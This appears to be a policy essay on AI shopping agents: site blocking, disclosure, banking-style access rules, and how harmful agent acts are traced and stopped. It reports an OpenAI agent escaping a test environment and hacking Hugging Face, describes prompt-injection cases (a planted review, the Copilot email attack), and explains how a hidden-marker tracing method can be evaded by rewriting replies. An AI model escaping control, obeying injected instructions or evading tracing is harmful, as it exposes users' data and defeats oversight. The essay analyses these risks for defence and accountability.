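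Becker also points out that agents don't get tired, can work in parallel and will tolerate delays that no person would. Many shop rules depend on human limits. For example, a shop might sell a discounted kettle to anyone who waits in an online queue, because few people will wait in forty queues at once.

Becker's remedy is an "Intermediation Principle", under which users and sites keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities whether or not an agent acts between them. A site would be able to recognize, serve and hold accountable the user, the agent and the agent's provider. This would require much more than a name in the user-agent string. Cloudflare plans to take the idea to standards bodies through a new coalition, whose members it has not named.

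The principle seems to bind shops too. If the relationship is supposed to stay the same, a shop that would have sold the user a kettle ought to sell it to the user's agent.

Disclosure can also protect users from being blocked for someone else's abuse. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a tool that shows a site operator when a recognized AI assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account. The operator can then act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses that assistant. But assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognize appear as ordinary traffic, so the site treats an agent that conceals itself well as a person.

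Becker argues that sites can't keep blocking intermediaries once most traffic comes from agents. That may eventually be true, but Becker gives no date, and agents made up a fraction of a percent of visitors in Packer's count. For now, a large shop would lose little by refusing them. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest here, since it offers tools to identify agents, control them and, as Cloudflare announced in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), charge them for access.

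### Why an honest agent might stay quiet

Amazon had said it would use a label to block Perplexity's Assistant, which gave Perplexity a practical reason not to label it. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Perplexity calls Amazon's position gatekeeping. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and an agent that just looks for the cheapest suitable kettle threatens Amazon's advertising income even if it behaves perfectly. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, but a right to refuse agents without giving reasons would let it block them for either security or commercial reasons.

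Digital rights advocates argue that people have always chosen their own software without asking websites for permission. Someone who reads a shop's pages through a screen reader or hides its ads doesn't have to tell the shop. A duty to disclose might cover these tools if lawmakers defined "agent" loosely. Amazon's definition, for example, could arguably include a password manager that logs in by itself.

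Users might also fear that labeling their agent will get them higher prices. A shop could infer from the label that the customer perhaps values their time and won't check the price themselves. But an agent can compare twenty shops in a minute, so a shop may instead have to offer it a better price. There is much less evidence for the fear of higher prices than for the fear of being blocked. It would be fairly easy to test by having labeled and unlabeled agents request the price of the same kettle at the same time.

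Privacy is a stronger objection, and Cloudflare concedes part of it. Lee and Becker want trust to pass from the site operator to the company that runs a bot, and then to the bot's end user. They admit that this may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest that small sources of traffic will need more private methods.

Sine (2026), in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, argues that AI agents may decide which businesses thrive online, and that a few platforms could become the internet's new toll booths. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and websites to small businesses, so the company has an interest in this. Still, AI companies could become gatekeepers as well as sites. If most people shopped through two or three agents, a duty on sites to admit them would strengthen the companies behind those agents. But a right to refuse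 agents wouldn't help small shops much. Amazon is big enough to block Muse, but a small kettle shop that did so would probably just lose the sale.

### What happened to agents that gave their names

The best available evidence on how shops treat declared agents comes from *Get In, Decide, Prove*, the October 2026 benchmark by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. The benchmark used two visitors that gave their names, a simple program and an automated browser, and neither ever tried to get around a barrier. It also used an ordinary browser on a person's own device, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step. This browser sent its usual identifying string.

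The team examined four merchants in full: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. All except the subscription service refused the declared visitors, but the ordinary browser could read the three sites that refused them.

The comparison can't establish that sites penalize agents for identifying themselves, although it looks that way. Unlike the declared probes, the ordinary browser ran on a person's device with the person present, and the researchers sent no undeclared automated visitor as a control. The sites may have refused the probes because of their name, or they may refuse any automation they detect. The probes also carried no cryptographic signature and weren't registered with any company that filters traffic, so a signed agent might fare better.

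The larger survey covered 555 home pages of merchants that two payment processors had named as clients. Both declared visitors could read 391 of them (70%). Neither could read 105, in some cases because of timeouts and other faults. Seventy-six sites (14%) actively challenged or refused both visitors, which is the better estimate of deliberate refusal. Travel sites had the worst results, with neither visitor able to read 15 of 35 home pages. All the requests were made during half an hour on September 30 from one location in Ontario, Canada, so sites that restrict visitors by country also count as refusals.

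Hardly any of these sites had stated a policy against the visitors. Only four disallowed them in robots.txt, while 63 refused requests for that file, so an agent trying to follow the rules couldn't find out what they were. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to help AI systems read a site, yet neither probe could read their home pages. Many site operators have probably never deliberately decided how to treat AI agents and are relying on whatever their security software does. The researchers identified a security service at 91 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one probe, and 61 of those 91 used the same one.

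Admission didn't guarantee a usable offer. At each of the four merchants, at least one of the user's conditions remained unconfirmed. For example, the resort's page gave a nightly rate but no tax, and two of the airline's pages gave conflicting information about refunds. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and event tickets to show total prices, but they may leave out government charges until just before payment. So a law requiring shops to admit agents wouldn't by itself let an agent tell whether an offer fits its user's budget.

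### A default set by one company

Cloudflare blocks agents by default from pages that display ads on newly joined domains. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, these blocks apply to verified bots and some unverified ones. On those pages, Cloudflare therefore refuses a verified agent just as it refuses an anonymous bot it has recognized.

That fits poorly with the aim Lee and Becker describe, of a web where honesty "earns you more access, not less". An honest agent does gain something, because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and a site operator who allows agents can let verified ones in. But on default settings, an agent has the best chance of reading a page with ads if nobody recognizes it as an agent.

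The default is easier to defend than some critics suggest. It doesn't affect shops without ads, and any customer can change it, including those on the free plan. Site operators can now also set separate rules for the most popular personal agents. A shop could admit Muse and refuse the rest, although this favors agents already popular enough to have their own setting.

Cloudflare filters traffic for so many websites that its defaults still matter a lot. Chowdhury sees publishers' welcoming of one company's defaults as a sign of how badly the older mechanisms had failed. Chowdhury says every mechanism that currently enforces terms of access depends on routing traffic through a particular company, so a publisher that runs its own server "gets a text file", while one on Cloudflare's free plan gets working controls.

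Cloudflare's treatment of Google shows how much bargaining power matters. In July, Cloudflare planned to block crawlers that combine search with AI training, such as Googlebot, on sites that had refused training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that in September the company added an option that tells these crawlers not to train on a site but still lets them index it. The compromise makes sense because few sites can do without visitors from Google, but a new agent that brings sites no customers could not expect similar treatment.

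### Can a shop refuse anyone it likes?

Sites can mostly refuse to admit agents. US antitrust law generally leaves companies free to choose whom they deal with, and the Supreme Court recognized only narrow exceptions in Verizon v. Trinko (2004). An agent provider would have to show more than that Amazon prefers its own assistant. The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to outsiders in hiQ, where it warned that letting companies decide who may collect public data they don't own could create "information monopolies". But that warning supported an injunction about public profiles and did not establish a general right to enter customer accounts.

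Disability law might help some users get their agents admitted. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their practices for disabled customers, and in Robles v. Domino's Pizza (2019) the Ninth Circuit applied the statute to a website connected to physical restaurants. A disabled customer who can't use a checkout without an AI agent could argue that a blanket ban on agents denies them service. The argument is weaker against an online-only shop, because the Ninth Circuit has tied the statute to physical places.

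European law goes further for the largest platforms. Under Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, companies designated as gatekeepers must give users, and third parties that users authorize, free and continuous access to the data those users provide or generate. Amazon's marketplace is covered, so a European customer could authorize a service to read their order history, one of the things Amazon objected to Muse doing. The right covers only data, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to accept an order from the service.

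### Laws about hidden bots

Lawmakers have regulated concealed automation before, but mostly to protect people from machines rather than to inform websites. The US statute closest to online shopping is the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states. For events at venues that hold more than 200 people, it prohibits bypassing technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep the queue fair. An AI agent that never reveals it is software still complies with the Act if it buys two tickets within the limit and bypasses no controls, but it may violate the Act if it bypasses a queue control to get them.

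The BOTS Act applies to event tickets, so it doesn't cover a purchase like a kettle. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a Stopping Grinch Bots Act, which would extend similar rules to other goods sold online, but it also targets circumventing a site's controls, not failing to identify an agent.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, does apply to some bots that don't identify themselves. It prohibits using a bot to interact with a person in California with intent to mislead them about its being artificial, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The statute defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are substantially all not the result of a person. An agent that buys a kettle through its user's account falls outside the law on several grounds. The user usually uses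 the account too, the shop's server isn't a person, and the agent isn't deceiving anyone about what it is buying.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that are meant to interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty is broader than California's because it doesn't depend on intent to deceive, but it protects only natural persons. An agent that fills in a checkout form is dealing with a server, so Article 50 probably doesn't apply. If the kettle arrives broken and the agent opens a chat with a shop employee, the employee probably has a right to know they are talking to an AI.

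A legislature that wanted to give websites a similar right would have to decide what obligations websites should have in return. The EU has already faced that choice for banks.

### Banks had to let them in

Customers gave early budgeting apps their online banking usernames and passwords. The apps logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the screen, a practice known as screen scraping. Banks complained that they couldn't tell an app from a thief, and the app makers replied that customers were entitled to use the apps. Amazon and the makers of shopping agents are now having much the same argument.

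The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave customers the right to let an outside service read their payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank could not insist on a contract with the service first. In return, the service had to register with a national regulator or get a license from it, carry insurance, and use the data only for what the customer had asked for. It also had to identify itself to the bank in every session.

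Technical rules that took effect in September 2019 required the service to identify itself with a certificate. For example, when a customer asks a budgeting app to check their balance, the app presents the bank with a certificate that states the company's name, its authorization number, and the kind of service it may provide. The bank verifies the certificate, has the customer confirm their identity, and releases the data. The bank can refuse the app only for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator.

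The directive also requires the bank to refund the customer first if a payment service starts a transfer the customer didn't authorize. The bank then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. A user whose agent mistakenly orders ten kettles has no comparable protection.

The arrangement worked less well than intended. Most banks built separate interfaces for outside services, of widely varying quality. Some banks made customers prove their identity twice or type in a long account number, and in 2020 the European Banking Authority told national regulators to make banks remove such obstacles. Customers also had to renew an app's access every 90 days, later extended to 180. Banks had little reason to do better, since they had to give free access to companies that might take their customers.

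The European Commission proposed a replacement in June 2023. It would require most banks to offer a dedicated interface and a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw permissions, and it would list the obstacles banks may not create. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on the reform in November 2025.

The United States has been less decisive. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the Act defines "consumer" to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for someone. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this right, which would require banks to share data through an interface, free of charge, with third parties a customer had authorized. Those third parties could use the data only as reasonably necessary for the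 service the customer requested, and their permission would lapse after a year unless renewed by the customer.

Banks sued immediately. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, then decided to rewrite it. It asked the public, among other things, whether "representative" covers only those who owe the consumer a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty. Providers of AI agents would face the same question if they claimed to be their users' legal agents. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. By then JPMorgan had begun negotiating fees with the companies that collect bank data for apps, which suggests that free access can disappear quickly without a rule to protect it.

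### Would the same bargain suit a kettle shop?

The part of the European banking rules that carries over best is the exchange of identification for access. If agents must identify themselves but have no right of entry, a shop can block them, and providers that expect to be blocked will look for ways not to comply. If agents can enter without identifying themselves, the shop has to guess which customers are software. European banks couldn't use a service's identifying certificate simply to shut out competitors, so the service lost little by presenting it.

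A shop account also resembles a bank account in some respects. The order history and saved address are the customer's own information, and a shop could offer searching, ordering and returns through an interface, as a bank offers balances and payments. Small shops wouldn't have to build their own. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that 28 of 429 merchant sites published a profile for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, and that 21 of the 28 ran on the same hosted shopping platform. The platform could presumably publish profiles for thousands of other shops.

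It makes sense for a regulator to examine a company that can empty someone's bank account, but licensing shopping agents in a similar way would be expensive, favor Meta and OpenAI over newcomers, and exclude people who run open-source agents on their own machines. The ACCESS Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2019, offers a lighter model. It would have required communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users to let people delegate control of their accounts to an outside service, which would have had to register with the FTC. Congress didn't pass it, but its size threshold and simple registration would suit large marketplaces reasonably well.

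The list of acceptable reasons for refusal would need to be longer than the one for banks. It should include fraud, excessive load and repeated orders that the user disowns. Whether to include lost advertising income is harder to decide, because Amazon earns a great deal from what shoppers see before checkout, whereas banks don't depend on showing customers ads. Letting sites refuse agents for this reason would make the right of entry almost useless where users most want it, but forbidding it might lead shops to raise prices or charge agents a fee. A small, published fee that applied equally to every agent would be tolerable, and might avoid the neglect that free access encouraged at banks. But a regulator would have to watch the amount, because a high fee, such as $15 on a $40 kettle, would amount to a refusal.

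Requiring sites to admit agents that identify themselves is hardest to justify for open pages. Someone who sends an agent to read a newspaper's free articles has no account or personal data there to retrieve, and the paper may earn nothing from the visit. Forcing the paper to admit such agents would take away income that helps keep its articles free. Cloudflare has observed that "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and on open pages it seems reasonable to let the site operator decide which visitors to admit. The exception might be tools that read a page aloud or enlarge it for the person who opened it, since that person still hears or sees what the publisher put there.

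## Can a harmful act by an agent be traced and stopped?

An AI agent that buys an unwanted kettle does little harm, but the same kind of software could also harass someone, pass the contents of an account to a thief, or overload a website. People then have to work out which agent did it and who sent it, and switch it off. The evidence usually exists, but it is split among different people and companies.

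### Who holds which record

A website can see what an AI agent did, but often not whose agent it was. The company that runs the AI model knows which accounts are using it, but can't tell which of its many sessions the website is complaining about. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test, and the explanation emerged only when the two investigations connected.

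After an ordinary visit by an AI agent, the records look roughly like this:

| Record | What it contains | Who can get it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's logs | Account, network address, times, pages opened, any signature | The site operator; others through a court | As long as the operator chooses, often weeks or months |
| The provider's logs | The user's instruction, what the model saw, the steps it took, the user's account with the provider | The provider; often the user; others through a court | Often about 30 days, or until the user deletes the task |
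| The user's device | Browsing history, cookies, perhaps the agent's own record | The user; police with a warrant; an opponent in a lawsuit | Until the user clears it |
| Payment records | Card, merchant, amount, time | The cardholder, the merchant and the banks; others through a court | Usually years |

The provider's logs are the most informative, but they may not last long. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) mentions a Google option that keeps logs for only 72 hours. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI keeps chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deletes them, then removes them within 90 days, so a user with something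 to hide can have these records erased.

A victim who doesn't know the user's name can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the site hand over its logs. If the logs lead to a provider, the victim needs a second order, and the provider may delete its record of the user before that order arrives. A letter asking the provider to preserve the record would help, but only if the victim knows which provider to write to.

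Tracing a harmful act to the user takes the fewest steps when the AI agent acted through an ordinary shop account, because the shop knows who its customer is. It takes many more if the agent used a throwaway account. Payment records can help even when the agent bought nothing, since the user may have paid the agent's provider for a subscription with a card in their own name.

The provider may not hold the whole record either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that nearly all of the 30 prominent AI agents they studied depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If a provider rents its model, the model's owner has the provider's account and the text that passed through the model, while the provider has the user's name and the record of clicks.

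Each party could also alter its own logs. Under Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal, the site would sign a receipt for every request it serves, without naming the user. It would add each receipt to a log in which every entry depends on the one before, so changing an entry later would break the chain.

### A number for each running agent

A provider may have a million copies of the same AI agent running at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that distinguish individual copies, so that investigators can attribute an act to one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance", which is roughly one user's session with an AI system.

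An ID might be "shopbot-4:7731", where the first part names the system and the second the instance. It could link to a description of the system's tests and limits, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started. A site needs protection against IDs that have been altered on their way to the site, invented in the provider's name, or taken from one agent and attached to another. Cryptographic signatures can provide much of this protection.

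The ID doesn't have to contain the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a license plate, which anyone can read, while a registry holds the driver's identity. The provider or a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity in the same way. Who may request the name, and on what grounds, is still an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether such systems would be practical at scale.

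An ID's usefulness depends partly on the legal rule that goes with it. The law could treat an agent's visit as the user's own, or as the provider's, making the provider responsible to the site. It could also make AI agents a separate class of visitor that must carry an ID and that sites may regulate as a class. The choice of rule mostly doesn't affect who can shut the agent off, but it does affect whom a victim can find and who has a reason to prevent the harm.

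### A user orders a harassment campaign

Suppose a user tells a remote agent to open forty accounts on a discussion site and post abuse about a former colleague every day for a month.

Treating the visits as the user's correctly places the blame on the user, who intended the harm. But the accounts have false names and the requests come from a data center, so the victim may not be able to find the user. The site can delete the accounts, but the agent can open more.

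If the law treats the visits as the provider's, the victim at least has a company to pursue once someone has traced the data center's address to it. The provider can stop the whole campaign by suspending one customer, and it has a strong reason to do so if it may have to pay damages. But a provider that is liable for every message may also become too cautious, and might refuse to help a tenant who wants to complain to a landlord for the fifth time.

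If agents were a separate class, the ID would show that one agent was running all forty accounts. The site could block that agent and report its ID number to the provider. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent splits the work among several others, perhaps from different companies. Because each ID links to the agent that created it, police can follow the links back to the scammer. The paper acknowledges that police could also trace the network addresses, so in this case the IDs mainly save time. A harasser can also avoid having an ID by choosing software without one.

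Chocron and colleagues designed a tracing method that doesn't need the user's cooperation. An investigator replies to the agent with text containing a hidden marker, notes when the agent reads it, and asks AI companies to search their logs from those few minutes for the marker. If the user isn't trying to hide, an invented reference code is enough. In tests on simulated conversations, the search recovered every code.

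A careful harasser could remove the code by having software rewrite each reply before the model sees it. The investigator can instead plant several traits, such as a particular tone or way of framing a subject, chosen secretly from a long list. With five traits, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. When the rewriting software knew the list and tried to remove every trait on it, the search found only 19.2% of the marked conversations. Using nine traits raised that to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would make the agent worse at its job.

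A match can help a company narrow down suspects, but false matches make it a poor reason to suspend anyone. If 10,000 conversations were under way during those minutes, a false-match rate of 1.5% would implicate about 150 innocent users. The method also fails if the agent ignores replies or uses a model running on the harasser's own computer.

### An injected instruction leaks an account

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to compare a kettle with one they bought before. Someone has planted a review with instructions for the agent to copy the user's order history and home address into a form on another website.

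The shop's logs show a customer looking at their own orders. The user may notice nothing until a stranger uses the information. Only the provider's logs are likely to contain the review, the agent's response to it and the address of the other website.

Something similar was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Researchers found in 2025 that hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues note that outsiders still couldn't tell why the attack worked. Copilot might have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or it might have distinguished the two and followed the hidden text anyway. These faults need different fixes, and investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to tell which one occurred.

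If the visit is legally the user's, the user has the most reason to prevent the leak but is the least able to. The user can't filter planted text and can only watch the agent and try to stop it before a leak, which may take only seconds. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but that users of two browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, could not easily intervene during a task.

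The provider can filter suspicious text and restrict where its agent sends personal data. Treating the visit as the provider's gives it more reason to do both. A separate class for agents helps the shop, which can hide the customer's address or ask the customer to confirm by phone if it knows an AI agent is in the account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from other traffic. If one planted review were hijacking hundreds of agents, the shop could close their channel while people continued to shop.

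The legal rule makes little difference to finding the attacker, since the best lead is the other website's address. The rule also can't undo the damage. Chan and colleagues recommend ways to reverse an agent's mistakes, as banks reverse fraudulent payments, but nobody can reliably take back a home address once a stranger has copied it.

### Ten thousand agents repeat one mistake

Suppose an update to a local agent contains a fault that makes it reload a page every second whenever a price is missing. If a shop's prices fail to load while 10,000 of these agents are looking for kettles there, the shop receives 10,000 requests a second and goes offline.

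Even if the shop knows the name of every customer involved here, that hardly helps. Each user sent one agent to buy one kettle and probably never saw the fault. If the visits legally count as the users' own, the shop has 10,000 possible defendants who each contributed almost nothing to the harm.

Treating the visits as the provider's works much better. The provider introduced the fault and can fix it for everyone with one update, and the shop can sue it alone for the whole loss. After the Perplexity ruling, the shop would probably have to sue over a local agent for trespass rather than under the CFAA, but an outage is the kind of harm a trespass claim requires.

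The shop still has to recognize the software. If the agents imitate Chrome, it sees 10,000 home connections and may suspect an attack by hijacked computers. Blocking them all would shut out its customers. Under a separate class, agents would carry a label that names only their provider, so the shop could refuse that provider's agents for an hour and still serve everyone else. Tracing harassment, however, requires a link to a person, which intrudes much more on privacy.

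### Reporting an agent and withdrawing its permission

*IDs for AI Systems* describes an agent that malfunctions on one service after another. Each service can block the agent, but it then moves on to the next. The agent's provider may treat one complaint as a fluke. If the services all report the same ID and someone at the provider reads the reports, the provider can connect the complaints, shut down the agent and tell its user.

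The incident reporting system proposed in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would accept reports from people and from other AI agents, filter out spurious ones, and pass the rest on for a response. It could catch faulty agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Ezell and colleagues want each report to include the exact version of the system, the tools it used, and logs with private details removed. Providers would keep fuller records for investigators, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

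Companies may hesitate to report faults that embarrass them. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, but expect that holding companies accountable will also require some government involvement. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though an outage at one online shop would probably not qualify.

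Revoking an AI agent's certificate could stop it faster than a lawsuit. An auditor might certify that an agent resists planted instructions, then withdraw the certificate after a leak, and sites that check certificates would turn the agent away. The proposal leaves open when an auditor should revoke one. It also warns that certificates can mislead, citing TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

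### Disclosure in both directions

Pattison and colleagues propose in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents should have to identify themselves and their users, and that sites, in turn, should have to disclose which agents they block and why. On pages a person could read anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it.

A site could restrict agents only in proportion to a concrete risk. The restriction would have to address that risk, be the mildest measure that would work, and do no more harm than good. The overloaded shop could slow the faulty agents, or block them until the provider fixed them, but it could not use the outage to justify permanently banning every AI agent. A site could cite server load, fraud or other people's privacy as a reason, but not competition with its own agent, and probably not lost advertising income.

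The proposal still allows some places to admit only people. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers noticed, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check articles.

They see a limited role for the FTC, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. A site might be doing that if it sells subscriptions while secretly blocking its subscribers' agents. This argument would not apply to Amazon's rules on agents, which Amazon publishes in its terms. A general right of access would need legislation, and Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026.

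The argument is weakest on providers' own interests. Pattison and colleagues reason that blocking a human helper can be fair because the helper may get something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself. That is true of the software, but its provider may earn a commission or keep the data. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data during a task as a breach of the user's trust, but the site has no direct way to detect it.

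### What deployed agents disclose

The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, which describes products as of December 31, 2025, suggests that the industry was far from any such arrangement. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default to users or third parties that the agent is AI. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check, while six used Chrome-like strings and local or home IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

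Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, but 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Four had no documented way to stop the agent. Of 240 entries about safety, 135 were empty, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

The researchers read public documents and did not test the products, so an empty entry may mean that a company has a safeguard it hasn't described. They gave each one four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies made substantive comments. The edition also predates Meta's widely used Muse.

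### What tracing costs everyone else

An ID that follows an agent from site to site can work like a tracking cookie. If someone uses one agent for shopping, medical questions and political news, sites that compare IDs could build a profile of that person. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that advertisers could use such profiles to influence agents, and that governments could force providers to name users. Attackers could learn which websites an agent visits often and plant instructions there. Using a new ID for each errand would reduce tracking but make it harder to link repeated harassment to the same agent.

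Keeping logs for a long time creates a similar risk. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but in 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered it to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people unconnected to the case. An agent's log can reveal more than a chat because it may include screenshots of the user's accounts. It seems reasonable to keep detailed records longer for agents that can spend money or post in public than for agents that only read pages.

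Small developers would find these duties harder to meet than OpenAI or Meta would. They would have to issue IDs, store logs securely and answer complaints at any hour. People who run their own agents might have to switch to a large provider just to get an ID. A free automated service could help by issuing IDs, as Let's Encrypt did with the certificates that secure websites, but developers would still have to answer complaints.

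The worst actors would avoid registering or use a stolen ID, and a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent person. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. They would still let unidentified agents use most services, under tighter limits. Those limits work only if the site can tell that the visitor is an agent. A limit on everyone is harder to evade. If the discussion site allowed only two new accounts a day from any one connection, the harasser's agent would need twenty days, or other connections, to open its forty accounts.
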